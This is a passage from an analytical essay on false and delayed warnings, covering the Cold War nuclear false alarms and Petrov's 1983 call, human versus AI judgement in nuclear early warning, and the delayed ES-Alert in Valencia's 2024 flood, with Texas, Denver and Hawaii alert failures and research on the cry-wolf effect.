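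The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first alarm, false missiles also appeared on the Pentagon's display. It later showed 220 land-based missiles as having already landed, according to Brown's Department of Defense memo to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (1980).

Officers at every post decided within minutes that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: no satellite or radar had detected a missile, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and the attack shown differed from post to post. The first reason was again the strongest, because the sensor readings were on the same display boards as the false numbers.

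The officers' informal judgement was quick enough for this emergency, but the formal process for making it official was too slow. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, and it ended 32 minutes after the first false reading. A real intercontinental missile launched at 2:26 would have landed by then.

The cause was a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's analysis to the other posts. It randomly replaced zeros with 2s in the part of the message that gave the number of missiles. This explains the counts of 2, 200 and 2,020, but not the 9,000 missiles displayed at one post for a few seconds on 28 May. NORAD's own screens received the data by another route and stayed normal, and its staff had no display of what they were sending to the other posts.

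It is unclear how close the alarm came to the president. In a memoir published years later and quoted by the National Security Archive, Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, gives a second-hand account of what Brzezinski told him. Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then called back to say 2,200. A minute before he meant to telephone Carter, Brzezinski learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The 2012 history dates this to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to June 1980. The 3 a.m. call fits June better, and in another document Odom says he had listened to the conference call on the night of the June alarm.

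### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported an American missile launch, and within minutes the count had risen to five. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty at the Serpukhov-15 control centre near Moscow, told his commander that the system was giving false information. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, a Peace Magazine article that draws on a Washington Post interview, reports that he took less than five minutes to do so. Investigators later found that a satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for a launch.

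Petrov had three reasons to doubt the alarm. Ground radar showed no missiles. He also expected a real attack to involve a barrage, not five missiles, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. Finally, he knew the satellites' weaknesses because he had worked on their software. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) reports that the satellites had entered service the year before without being fully ready.

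The lack of radar detections was weak evidence of a false alarm, because the radars could detect a missile only well after launch. If they needed about as long as the older American ones, they would have detected nothing in the first five minutes even of a real attack, and Petrov could not have used the lack of detections in that time to tell whether the alarm was false.

Petrov must therefore have relied more on his doubt that an attack would be so small, and the strength of that doubt depends on how he thought a war would start. Suppose a real attack would begin with five missiles or fewer one time in 50, while a faulty satellite would report that few one time in two. Seeing five would then make an attack 25 times less likely, relative to a fault, than before. But Soviet leaders also feared a sudden strike aimed at themselves, which might need few missiles. If Petrov had thought a war was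 likely to begin that way, a report of five missiles would have been much weaker evidence of a fault.

The three cases show why neither kind of evidence is enough by itself:

| Alarm | Independent sensors | Pattern of the supposed attack |
|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Showed no missiles; decisive | Realistic, so no help |
| June 1980 | Showed no missiles; decisive | Erratic numbers, so strong support |
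| September 1983 | Probably too early for radar to help | Suspiciously small |

### The argument for human judgement

Many people take these cases as proof that a person must stand between the machine and the decision. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Warning systems will sometimes report attacks that are not happening.
2. A state that acts on such a report could start a nuclear war.
3. In 1979, 1980 and 1983, people recognised the reports as false in time.
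4. They used judgement that a machine could not have supplied.
5. A person should therefore judge every report before a state acts on it.

Nobody seriously disputes that false reports will continue. Brown himself warned Carter that some unrelated fault might one day cause another.

It is less certain how close such a report brings a state to war. Bartholomew (1980), in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, told the US secretary of state that the computer was only a burglar alarm and played no direct part in decisions to retaliate. Hart and Goldwater also thought the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war. But GAO (1985), the congressional audit office, testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements can be true, because starting bomber engines is a premature reaction but still far from launching an attack. Bruce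 Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, thought the gap between the two was narrowing, because by the late 1970s US plans included firing missiles before the incoming ones had landed. He believed this weakened the requirement to confirm an attack first.

The Soviet alert had already gone automatically to the general staff when Petrov made his decision. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), the retired Russian general Vladimir Dvorkin told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for radar confirmation anyway. If Dvorkin was right, Petrov spared his superiors a very dangerous quarter of an hour but may not have prevented a war.

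The evidence for Petrov's reasoning comes largely from his own accounts, which he gave years afterwards and which are inconsistent. In the 2015 interview he said he had been "only 50/50" and had no time to consider whether he might start a world war. A year later he said he had followed his gut over logic and refused to be the cause of one, according to GBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017). The miners' memories conflicted too, so the inconsistency is no reason to think he invented the story, but a theory of good judgement should not rest on any one version of it. He claimed less for himself than his admirers did, saying in 2004 that foreigners exaggerated his heroism, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*.

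We also see only alarms that ended without a war, because few people would be left to study one that led to nuclear war. The four American threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980, together with Petrov's alarm, make five serious false warnings. Even if all five were equally dangerous, their peaceful endings are consistent, by the usual 95 per cent standard, with a chance of war per alarm anywhere from zero to 45 per cent. The true chance was probably far below 45 per cent, but five alarms are too few to show it.

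Human judgement seems to have been least necessary for catching the errors in the American cases. Officers noticed that the sensors disagreed with the display, a comparison software can make in a fraction of a second. People mattered more in June 1980, when they noticed that the numbers made no sense, and most in 1983, when Petrov had little independent data. He relied on general knowledge about wars and new machines, which would have been hard to program in advance.

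These successes are also weak proof of skill because an officer who called every alarm false without looking at the screen would have been right all three times, and right about all 147 conferences. He would have been wrong about a real attack. In 1980 Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not "cause a real alarm to be ignored". The successes show that people can reject a false alarm, but they are no evidence that the same people would accept a true one. Training might help, as the experiment with cadets suggests, but officers cannot practise on a real nuclear attack.

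Human approval still makes sense for launching, because retaliation cannot save anyone whom the incoming missiles are about to kill, while launching on a false alarm would begin the war the system exists to prevent. If a mistaken launch were 100 times as harmful as a justified one was beneficial, launching would require a 99 per cent probability that the attack was real. Attacks are so rare that one alarm from one system could hardly establish that. Starting bomber engines does little harm and can be reversed in seconds, so a much lower threshold is reasonable, and Hart and Goldwater defended the decision to start them as prudent.

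Even reversible steps are more dangerous if the other side can see them. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert and set off a chain reaction, a US defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

### Sagan's objection: safeguards can cause accidents

In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding a safeguard, the usual response to a near miss, can make a complex system less safe. Each safeguard adds parts that can fail and connections through which a fault can spread. It also makes the system harder to understand, and people may take less care if they believe a backup will catch their mistakes.

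The false warning of June 1980 supports the argument that safeguards can themselves cause failures. As a safeguard, NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts so that they could tell the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, so a single faulty chip could make a line test look like an attack by changing the zeros to other digits.

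The response to the first alarm helped cause another. The National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications* records that NORAD added software meant to catch the error and put the computers back into their 3 June configuration. On 6 June the false missile readings returned, the new software did not stop them, and Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again. The officers' conference ended four minutes after the first false reading, but the crews stayed on alert until 17 minutes after it.

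On 3 June, the duty officer called a threat assessment conference to settle the matter. The crew of the Pacific Command's airborne command post followed the procedure for such conferences and took off, although NORAD had already confirmed that there was no threat.

Sagan also thought the outcome depended partly on circumstances. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles then, or if relations had been in crisis, the sensor data would have been less clear and the officers more inclined to believe the display. By his account, defence officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape rather than admit that the organisation had designed its system badly.

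Safeguards can help, since direct links from the sensors gave officers the means to catch both American errors. But a safeguard that supplies independent evidence differs from one that adds another step to the same chain, and most of the repairs after June 1980 reflected this difference. NORAD removed missile counts from the line-test message and installed a display of its own outgoing messages. Brzezinski's memorandum to President Carter reported a permanent secure telephone link between the command centres. The Joint Chiefs ordered commanders not to raise their forces' readiness on NORAD's processed data unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat, according to a Pacific Command history published by the National Security Archive.

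Waiting for radar to confirm a warning before acting reduces the risk of responding to a false alarm but raises the risk of responding too late. A missile launched from a submarine can arrive within minutes and might destroy the radar needed to confirm the attack.

### What governments have said about AI

Governments have promised human control most clearly over the decision to launch. In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The United States made a similar commitment in its Nuclear Posture Review that year. Britain also promised, in its 2022 defence AI strategy, to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control however it uses AI in its strategic systems.

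In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, jointly affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covered only the decision itself. The following month the US Congress used its annual defence act to make it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for human action to carry out a president's decision.

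Russia was not a party to either joint statement. Perimeter, a Soviet system developed in the 1980s, shows how far a state might automate retaliation while technically keeping people involved. If the system lost contact with the leadership and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the remaining missiles.

The word "informing" in the Western commitment appears to include warning, but the commitment does not specify what the person must be able to check. An officer who approves an AI system's assessment after seeing only its conclusion would satisfy a promise of human involvement, yet could be misled as easily as an officer who saw only NORAD's false numbers. A promise that the officer would also see the raw readings from two kinds of sensor would be a stronger safeguard.

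None of these texts bans AI from analysing sensor data, and there is a reasonable case for using it. In November 1979, software could have flagged the disagreement between sensors and displays before an officer noticed it. In 1983, a program that compared each detection with the positions of the sun, the clouds and the satellite might have identified a reflection. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences in 18 months. Better sorting could also spare officers some of these, and perhaps leave them less used to dismissing alarms.

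An AI system can be trained on real launches, because states test missiles and send up rockets. Its examples of nuclear attack, however, would have to come from simulations like the one NORAD's staff mistook for a real attack. Automation is therefore easier to justify for identifying missiles than for deciding whether a war has begun. Even in identifying missiles, software that filters out false detections could reject a real one before the officer sees it. A safer design would keep doubtful detections, flag them and show the officer why they are doubtful.

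## Late flood warnings in Valencia and Texas

Unlike the missile officers, who had to recognise a false alarm, officials in the Spanish province of Valencia faced a real flood on 29 October 2024. Some towns were already under water when the warning reached phones, almost three hours after someone first proposed it. The flood killed 234 people in the province, the figure the investigating judge adopted two years later, according to Europa Press' *La jueza de la dana estudia si incluye una nueva víctima mortal*. In November 2026 she was still examining possible further victims.

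The warning was an ES-Alert, a message that Spain's regional governments can send to every mobile phone in a chosen area. The judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, is investigating Salomé Pradas, then the regional minister for justice and the interior, and Emilio Argüeso, her deputy for emergencies, over their handling of the emergency. Both deny criminal responsibility, and no court has yet ruled on it.

### Who was supposed to watch the Poyo ravine

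The Poyo ravine, which is dry for most of the year, runs from the hills around Chiva to the towns south of the city of Valencia, where many of the victims lived. Hardly any rain fell in those towns that day, so people there had little reason to expect a flood and depended on someone noticing the water upstream.

The Júcar river authority (CHJ), a national government body, has an automatic gauge in the ravine that measures the flow. The CHJ says in a press note that its network monitors flows continuously so that the emergency authorities can assess the danger and decide what to do (CHJ, 2024). By this account, the CHJ supplies the readings, and the regional government's emergency centre has to judge what they mean for the towns downstream.

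The centre also received emails about particular rivers. Gobierno de España's *Respuesta del Gobierno* (2024), a reply to a parliamentary question, lists four about the river Magro between 11:21 and 12:06 that morning, followed by others about the Poyo. According to figures the river authority released after the flood, an email at 16:13 reported that the Poyo's flow was about 29 cubic metres a second and falling. The next, at 18:43, reported 1,686, nearly 60 times as much. For the two and a half hours between them, anyone relying on the emails had no sign that the Poyo was rising.

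Jorge Suárez, the most senior civil servant in the regional emergency service that day, blames the river authority for this. He told a committee of the Spanish parliament that the authority was responsible for the ravines and reported the change "very late", according to El Periódico's *El funcionario clave en el Cecopi achaca el retraso del Es Alert*. He added that the 18:43 email never reached the officials' coordination meeting. He and the river authority disagree about whether the centre should have been following the gauge itself or could wait for someone to report a change.

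Each side therefore had reason to think the other was watching. The complaint about the emails is fair, since an authority that reports a river falling ought to report quickly when it rises again. But it doesn't explain why nobody at the emergency centre looked for a newer reading during a red weather warning. Suárez himself said the service lacked the capacity to analyse incoming information.

The regional government had also assigned forest firefighters to watch the ravine directly, but they withdrew, and Suárez said he learned of this only days later. In September 2026 the judge called that watch "vital" and accused Pradas of evading responsibility for it (Marco, 2026, *La jueza de la dana reprocha a Pradas la "elusión de responsabilidades"*). A week before the flood, a senior official had acknowledged errors in the service's system for tracking risks. He proposed a meeting with a Valencian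 weather association to discuss them on the afternoon of 29 October, the day of the flood (Marco, 2026, *Un alt funcionari va reconéixer, set dies abans de la dana, errors*).

### The afternoon of 29 October

Much of the account of the meeting comes from witnesses, some of whom have an interest in the outcome. The police messages in the timeline come from radio recordings that the judge added to the case in November 2026, which Infobae's *La jueza de la dana une a la causa comunicaciones de Policía* (2026) describes. The weather agency's early call is in a chronology from the environment ministry, MITECO (2024).

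| Time | Gauges, messages and reports | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| 07:31 | The state weather agency phones regional civil protection to say that the south coast of Valencia province is now under a red warning | |
| 12:02 | Police in Riba-roja report the Poyo full from bank to bank, although rain there stopped an hour ago | |
| About 12:30 | First rise of the Poyo, by the river authority's account | |
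| 13:07 | Police say the Poyo has overflowed completely, with people trapped in two vehicles | Firefighters, police and aircraft go to the rescue |
| 16:13 | Email: the Poyo is down to about 29 cubic metres a second | |
| 17:00 | | The coordination meeting starts, concentrating on the inland towns of Utiel and Requena |
| 17:15 to 17:20 | | Suárez proposes a mass alert |
| 17:30 | The Forata dam, on the Magro, is at risk | Attention turns to the dam |
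| 18:00 to 18:15 | | The meeting pauses; Suárez tells a technician to prepare an alert about the dam |
| 18:28 | | The national government's civil protection chief in Valencia starts calling to urge an alert |
| 18:43 | Email: the Poyo is at 1,686 cubic metres a second | The email does not reach the meeting, according to Suárez |
| 19:00 to 19:10 | A bridge has collapsed in Paiporta, on the Poyo | The meeting resumes |
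| About 19:30 | Water reaches Benetússer | |
| 19:50 | | Suárez receives the order to send an alert |
| 20:11 | Benetússer is under a metre and a half of water | The alert reaches phones |
| 20:57 | | A second alert goes out, advising people to go to upper floors |

The police recordings show that the ravine was dangerous by midday and help explain why the danger seemed to pass. Soon after one o'clock an officer relayed witness reports that the water might have dropped slightly. Police in Chiva said the rain there had stopped more than an hour earlier. The first rise did subside, but a much larger one followed. The recordings don't establish that anybody in the regional emergency centre heard the messages that day.

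### Why it took from 17:15 to 20:11

The alert was delayed by two hours and 56 minutes. Nobody ordered it for the first two hours and 35 minutes, and preparing and sending it took the other 21 minutes, so faster software could have saved little time. Even if phones had received the message the moment Suárez got the order, water would already have been in the streets of Benetússer for about 20 minutes.

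Officials spent much of the time on the Forata dam, which Suárez said "hijacked" all the information from about 17:30. Their concern was understandable, because a dam failure could have killed a great many people, but they then treated the dam as the condition for alerting anyone. El Ideal Gallego's *Un técnico de Emergencias declara que Pradas le ordenó* reports the testimony of Juan Ramón Cuevas, the technician preparing the message. He said he worked from a template in three languages with a limit of 600 characters, and that after 15 or 20 minutes Suárez told him to forget it because the dam was not in "scenario 3", meaning that it was not about to break. The dam's improved outlook was a good reason to drop a message about the dam, but people still needed a warning about flooding from other sources.

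Outside pressure did not speed up the alert. Patricia García Pérez, the national government's civil protection chief in Valencia, told the judge that a colleague in Madrid had phoned to ask why nobody had sent one. Plaza reported in *La jefa de Protección Civil confirma a la jueza de la dana* that Suárez didn't answer her call at 18:29, so she called his subordinate, who asked him and was told, "Yes, we're handling it". When the meeting resumed, she said, Suárez read out a text for towns below Forata. Participants mentioned trouble in towns beside the Poyo ravine, but nobody named the ravine itself until after 20:00.

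The officials also argued about whether they could legally restrict people's movements. Suárez thought they could, others doubted it, and he referred the question to Pradas. The regional government's lawyers were consulted by phone. Meanwhile José Manuel Cuenca, chief of staff to the regional president, Carlos Mazón, messaged Pradas to rule out confining people to their homes. Cuenca maintains that his comments weren't binding orders. The alert didn't have to wait for the legal question to be settled, because it could advise people to go upstairs without restricting their movements.

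Fear of alarming people slowed the decision or weakened the message. Some officials thought an alert might be alarmist. Suárez also said that the head of the provincial fire service, José Miguel Basset, warned of a "stampede effect" if the message told people to go to upper floors, and that the first alert left out this advice as a result. A stampede seems much less likely among families climbing the stairs of their own buildings than in a crowded stadium, and research on disasters has generally found mass panic to be rare.

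The edits to wording delayed the alert less than the ridicule of them suggests. In a ruling of April 2026, the judge listed language queries from Pradas and the president of the provincial council among the causes of delay. They included whether to write "tipo" or "tipus" and whether "Valencia" needed an accent, according to El Periódico's *La jueza de la dana cerca a Pradas*. Those involved said the changes took a few minutes, and Suárez said the last one took one minute. The changes to the content did more harm. The 20:11 message included advice to avoid travelling, but none to keep out of garages or go upstairs, and most of Benetússer's 11 dead were trapped in garages.

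An earlier draft, which the judge obtained in December 2025, would have ordered people to stay indoors, which might not have been safe either. Marco (2026) reports in *La jueza de la dana dice que faltaron "alertas y comunicaciones precisas"* that in November 2026 the judge called confinement a mistaken measure for ground floors and garages. The checks concerned the dam, the law and the spelling. Someone who asked where the water would go could have improved the text in a minute.

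### What the judge alleges and what the officials answer

The judge ruled in April that an alert could have gone out at about 17:20, using the text in Suárez's notebook, which told people to go to high ground immediately. She found that the system was working, needed no approval from the national government, and took only two and a half minutes to validate the first message. She also rejected Pradas's claim that the content was entirely a matter for technicians. In a recording from the meeting, Pradas says she wants to see the next message before it goes out. Cuevas testified that Pradas handed him the text on paper just before 19:50 and told him not to send it until she said so.

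The judge's 17:20 is the right time for Utiel and Requena, the towns the proposal was meant to alert, but less convincing for the towns on the Poyo. By Suárez's account, nobody was proposing to alert the Poyo towns then, and the last email officials had seen showed the ravine falling. An alert limited to the inland towns would not have reached phones in Benetússer. For the towns on the Poyo, the 18:43 email is a fairer starting point. If officials had acted on it at once and taken the same 21 minutes to send the message, it would have arrived at 19:04, about 26 minutes before the water reached Benetússer, which would have given people there ample time to go upstairs. Paiporta, further up the ravine, would have had much less time or none, so a warning there depended on someone following the gauge before 18:43.

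Pradas and Argüeso also disagree about which of them was in charge. The regional flood plan gives command to the head of the emergency agency, Argüeso, during lesser emergencies, and to the minister, Pradas, at a level called situation 2. Argüeso says that once officials had declared situation 2 and set up the coordination meeting, command was hers alone. Pradas replies that officials declared it area by area and that it covered the whole province only from 19:00, according to Europa Press' *Pradas reprocha a Argüeso que le quiera trasladar la "responsabilidad exclusiva"*. She denies that she alone controlled the alert. The judge says situation 2 was extended to the whole province at 19:20. By either account, it did not yet cover the whole province at 18:43, so the plan could have put different people in command of neighbouring districts affected by the same flood.

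In October 2026 the judge went further and wrote that there were clear indications that Pradas and Argüeso could have prevented some deaths in La Torre, a district of the city of Valencia. Infobae's *Dos años después de la DANA, la Justicia aún busca respuestas* (2026) reports that she must still establish a causal link for each death. The region's high court has twice refused to investigate Mazón, who was away from the decision-making centres during the critical hours. It found no solid basis for attributing a crime to him and insufficient evidence that he took part directly in the decision to send the alert. The judge has extended her investigation by six months from 30 October 2026.

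### The late alert of September 2026

On 16 September 2026, torrential rain flooded streets and metro stations in and around Valencia, trapped cars and closed the airport. Nobody was reported hurt. The regional government sent an ES-Alert at 22:08, after the heaviest rain had passed. The message was much better than the first one of 2024 because it told people to avoid travel, keep away from ravines and go to upper floors if the water rose. One group of bereaved families called the text "more or less correct" but asked what use it was with roads already cut and garages flooded, according to Europa Press' *Asociación Victimas Mortales DANA dicen que el Es-alert llegó tarde*.

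The new regional president, Juanfran Pérez Llorca, defended the timing in Europa Press' *Llorca defiende el criterio "técnico" y "acertado" en el envío del ES-Alert* (2026). He said that since the 2024 flood the region had sent preventive alerts only when the weather agency issued a red warning, and this warning was orange. The emergencies minister, Juan Carlos Valderrama, had asked the agency at 17:00 whether it might turn red, and was told this was very unlikely. Officials eventually sent the alert because the rain looked more like what they would expect under a red warning and the ravines might rise further.

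A red-warning rule speeds the decision when the forecast is right, but if the forecast is too low, as it was here, people must wait for officials to notice what is already happening. Europa Press' *Asociación Damnificados DANA critica "la tardanza" del Es-Alert a las 22:08 horas* quotes another victims' association, which pointed out that flood alerts for the Poyo and the Magro were active before the mass message. A sharp rise at a gauge could have been a second reason to alert people, whatever the colour of the forecast warning.

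Valderrama also said that people might stop taking the alerts seriously if officials overused them, according to El Español's *Pérez Llorca defiende que la hora del envío del Es-Alert* (2026). Catalonia faced this difficulty the same month. On 8 September the authorities there sent a preventive alert and universities cancelled classes, but the storm never fully broke. They sent no preventive alert before a later storm, though they sent two alerts during it. A flood in that storm swept away a car in Olivella and killed the person inside. Nació Digital's *Parlon intenta fer pedagogia de l'ES-Alert després del temporal* reports that the forecast for the later storm did not meet Catalonia's criteria for a preventive alert, so the earlier false alarm may not be why officials sent none.

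### Kerr County, 4 July 2025

The National Weather Service warned Kerr County, Texas, in good time, but the local warning came late. The Service issued a flood watch for the county at 1:18 pm on 3 July 2025. At 1:14 am on 4 July its forecasters issued a flash-flood warning for parts of Kerr and neighbouring Bandera counties. They marked the expected damage as "considerable", which automatically sends a warning to mobile phones without any county official's consent. At 4:03 am they raised the warning to a flash-flood emergency, their most serious category.

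The county had its own opt-in phone alert service, CodeRED. In a dispatch recording from 4:22 am, a firefighter near the Guadalupe River asks whether the sheriff's office can use it to tell Hunt residents to find higher ground. The dispatcher replies that a supervisor has to approve it. KSAT, a San Antonio television station, reported that the first alert reached some residents about 90 minutes later and others only after 10 am. Those times come largely from recipients, not from a county log of when the alerts were sent.

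| | Valencia, 29 October 2024 | Kerr County, 4 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First warning sent to phones | 20:11 | 1:14 am |
| First known proposal or request for an alert from local officials | About 17:15 | 4:22 am |
| Alert from local officials reaches phones | 20:11 | About 5:50 am for some residents |
| Time from request to receipt | 2 hours 56 minutes | About 1 hour 30 minutes |

More than 100 people died in the county, many of them at riverside camps and cabins. County leaders were slow to learn of the danger. The emergency management coordinator later told state legislators that he had been ill and was asleep until about 5:30 am, and the county's chief executive was out of town. An approval step fails badly at night if the approver has to be woken first. In this case, a supervisor also had little to check, because the firefighter was reporting water he could see.

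But the late local warning cannot fully explain the deaths, because people died even though federal forecasters had issued a warning three hours before the firefighter's call. Some had no signal, others were asleep, and many of the children at the camps had no phones. The federal warning also covered a large area, and the average Weather Service office issues dozens of flash-flood warnings a year. A county message that the river was rising at Hunt would have been more urgent. Sending too many such messages would make them stand out less, and Kerrville's city manager, Dalton Rice, said afterwards that officials had not wanted to cry wolf.

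### Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

Officials in Spain and Texas gave the same reason for holding back. The idea is plausible, and the evidence for it is mixed.

The strongest support comes from tornado casualties. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter analysed US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where more of the warnings had been false, after allowing for other differences between the tornadoes and the places they struck. An increase of one standard deviation in the false alarm ratio, which is a typical difference between areas, went with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries.

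This result deserves weight because deaths matter more than survey answers. But the study did not observe how people responded to warnings. Areas with many false alarms may also differ from other areas in ways the calculation missed, such as how many people live far from a solid shelter.

Joseph Trainor and colleagues studied behaviour more directly in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015). They compared survey answers about protective action with the official false alarm ratio in each respondent's county, and found that people in counties with higher ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. But the official ratio did not predict how many false alarms people thought they had received, and respondents disagreed about what counted as one. If people don't know their county has more false alarms, it's hard to say how the false alarms changed their behaviour.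 Either false alarms affect people in ways they can't report, or something else about those counties is responsible.

JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) found the opposite in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, using four surveys with 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. Again, people's impressions did not match the official false-alarm ratios, but neither a county's actual ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people would take protective action. People who believed that more warnings were false were, if anything, more likely to act. Surveys like this partly measure what people believe they would do, which may be more than they actually do when a warning arrives at 3 am.

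An older study of hurricanes also found little sign of the effect. For *Crying Wolf* (1998), Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed South Carolina residents after two hurricanes in one summer. Officials had called for evacuations both times, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. The first false alarm had little influence on people's decisions about the second storm. The study covered only two storms, however, and people could see from the forecasts that both were near misses, whereas a flood warning looks more like a mistake when the street stays dry.

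Experiments can change the false alarm rate while keeping everything else the same. For *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people decide on each simulated winter night whether to salt a town's roads. Software advised them, and some groups got more false alarms than others. Both very high and very low false alarm rates led to worse decisions. A slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Giving people the probability of freezing improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice. Salting roads is very different from responding to a flood, but the result suggests that an agency may gain more by stating its uncertainty than by suppressing a few doubtful warnings.

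Rare floods are harder to study, because few people have lived through enough warnings. Yohei Sawada, Rin Kanai and Hitomu Kotani (2022) used a computer model to explore how trust, memory and flood warnings affect one another. They found that changes in trust mattered more in a society protected from frequent floods than in one that floods often. They built the model on the assumption that the cry-wolf effect exists, so it can't be used to test whether it does. But their results suggest that tornado studies could understate the effect for a system like ES-Alert. In a US district where 71 of 100 warnings have been false, one more false alarm raises the share from 71 to 71.3 per cent. For someone whose phone has sounded only twice before, it could be a third of all the warnings they have experienced.

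Missed events can also damage trust. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues (2015) combined a large regional survey with Weather Service records in *False Alarms and Missed Events*. People who thought their warning system was prone to false alarms or missed events trusted the service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would act on a future warning. The response to the September alert in Valencia fits that finding. One bereaved families' association said its members still had no confidence in the people meant to protect them, referring to a warning that had come too late.

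The warning threshold formula shows how large the cry-wolf effect would have to be to justify waiting. Suppose a timely warning prevents a loss L, and a false alarm makes the next real warning less useful by a share d. The false alarm then costs dL, and putting that in place of C gives a threshold of

p > d / (1 + d)

If one false alarm made the next real warning 10 per cent less useful and did no other harm, a warning would be justified whenever the probability of a flood was above about 9 per cent. If the reduction were 30 per cent, which would be very large for a single alarm, the threshold would be 23 per cent. Disruption from the alert itself would raise these thresholds somewhat, and so would a loss of usefulness that lasted through several later floods.

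Fear of raising a false alarm can therefore be a sound reason to hold back a warning when the chance of a flood is a few per cent, as it might be with an orange forecast the evening before. After the meeting in Valencia resumed at about 19:10, the national government's representative told those present that the water had brought down a bridge in Paiporta. A flood warning for the Poyo towns could no longer be a false alarm, so this fear was not a reason to wait.

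## Who may issue, hold and cancel a warning, and who answers for it

The two officials under investigation in Valencia disagree about which of them was in command. Emergency plans usually name one person to try to prevent such disputes, but they also need separate rules for the powers to issue, hold back and cancel a warning. For example, someone in Denver issued a warning too easily, and Hawaii had no plan for withdrawing one.

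### Issuing: the Denver sirens

On a Monday in June 2026, tornado sirens sounded around Denver, Colorado, although the National Weather Service had issued no tornado warning for the city. A fire department employee had set them off by hand after receiving a non-emergency 911 call about an unconfirmed tornado. He skipped the city's procedures, which require staff to verify such a report first, according to CBS News' *Denver tornado alarms sounded by mistake when official "skipped" protocols, officials say*. One family spent nearly an hour in their basement before learning that it was a mistake.

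His reaction was understandable, because the city was under a tornado watch and a severe thunderstorm warning at the time, as Denver7 reported. If a timely siren prevents 20 times as much harm as a false one causes, sounding it is justified when the chance of a tornado is above about 5 per cent, and an eyewitness report on such a day might well put the chance above that. The better argument against him is that he could have checked with one phone call. Forecasters were watching the same storms on radar and could have given him evidence that didn't come from the original caller.

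Three groups can sound Denver's sirens: the emergency management office, the airport and a special team in the fire department. The city gave all three access so that someone could always act quickly, but it began reviewing the policy after the false alarm. If each group is out of reach 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, nobody would be available for one tornado in ten with one group in charge, compared with one in 1,000 with three. But if each group makes one mistake every ten years, having three groups also means three false alarms a decade instead of one. If a missed tornado is far worse than a false siren, taking access away from two groups would be a poor solution. Denver could instead keep all three and require whoever uses the manual control to enter who confirmed the report.

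The siren was Denver's third improper alert of the year. In January a software fault sent a message meant for two blocks to the whole city, and in April an official reportedly alerted the whole city by accident after a robbery. Denver could let one person alert a few blocks but require two people to alert the whole city. That rule might have stopped the April message, but it would not have stopped the January one, because staff had chosen the right area and the software sent the message beyond it.

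### Holding: a delay that nobody has to decide on

Holding a warning means sending nothing, so a hold can last for hours without anyone deciding that it is better not to warn people. In Kerr County, the dispatcher who said a supervisor had to approve the phone alert was not arguing against sending it, and the firefighter by the river could not overrule the delay.

A hold on a warning needs a time limit and a named official who is responsible for it. The official could have ten minutes to approve a flood alert, reject it with a written reason or extend the hold once. An inquiry could then establish whether the official had judged the danger to be small or nobody had read the message. This procedure would not work for earthquake alerts, which leave no time for review.

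A second route to the public also limits the damage when one authority is slow to issue a warning. Federal forecasters could send warnings to phones in Kerr County without the county's consent, so the county could delay only its own message. Two routes can produce contradictory advice, but that seems a smaller risk than letting one absent supervisor block both.

### Cancelling: 38 minutes in Hawaii

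At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent an alert to phones and broadcasters across the state, warning that a ballistic missile was on its way. No sensor had detected a missile. A night-shift supervisor had started a surprise drill by playing a recorded message to the day shift. The recording contained the word "exercise", but also the phrase "this is not a drill". A warning officer chose the live alert and confirmed his choice when the software prompted him.

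The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and phone networks, investigated. The officer said he had believed the attack was real, but others in the room understood that it was an exercise. According to Next TV's *FCC*, the agency could not establish whether his account was true.

The agency realised its mistake almost at once. MPR News (2018) reported that it told the governor at 8:09. According to the timeline in the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Alerting* (2018), staff began cancelling the alert at 8:10, when it arrived on their own phones. By 8:13 they had used the cancel function, which stopped the system from repeating the alert but sent nothing to people who had already received it. The agency posted on social media at 8:20, and the governor repeated the post at 8:24, a delay he blamed on not knowing his Twitter password. The correction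 did not reach phones and broadcasters until 8:45.

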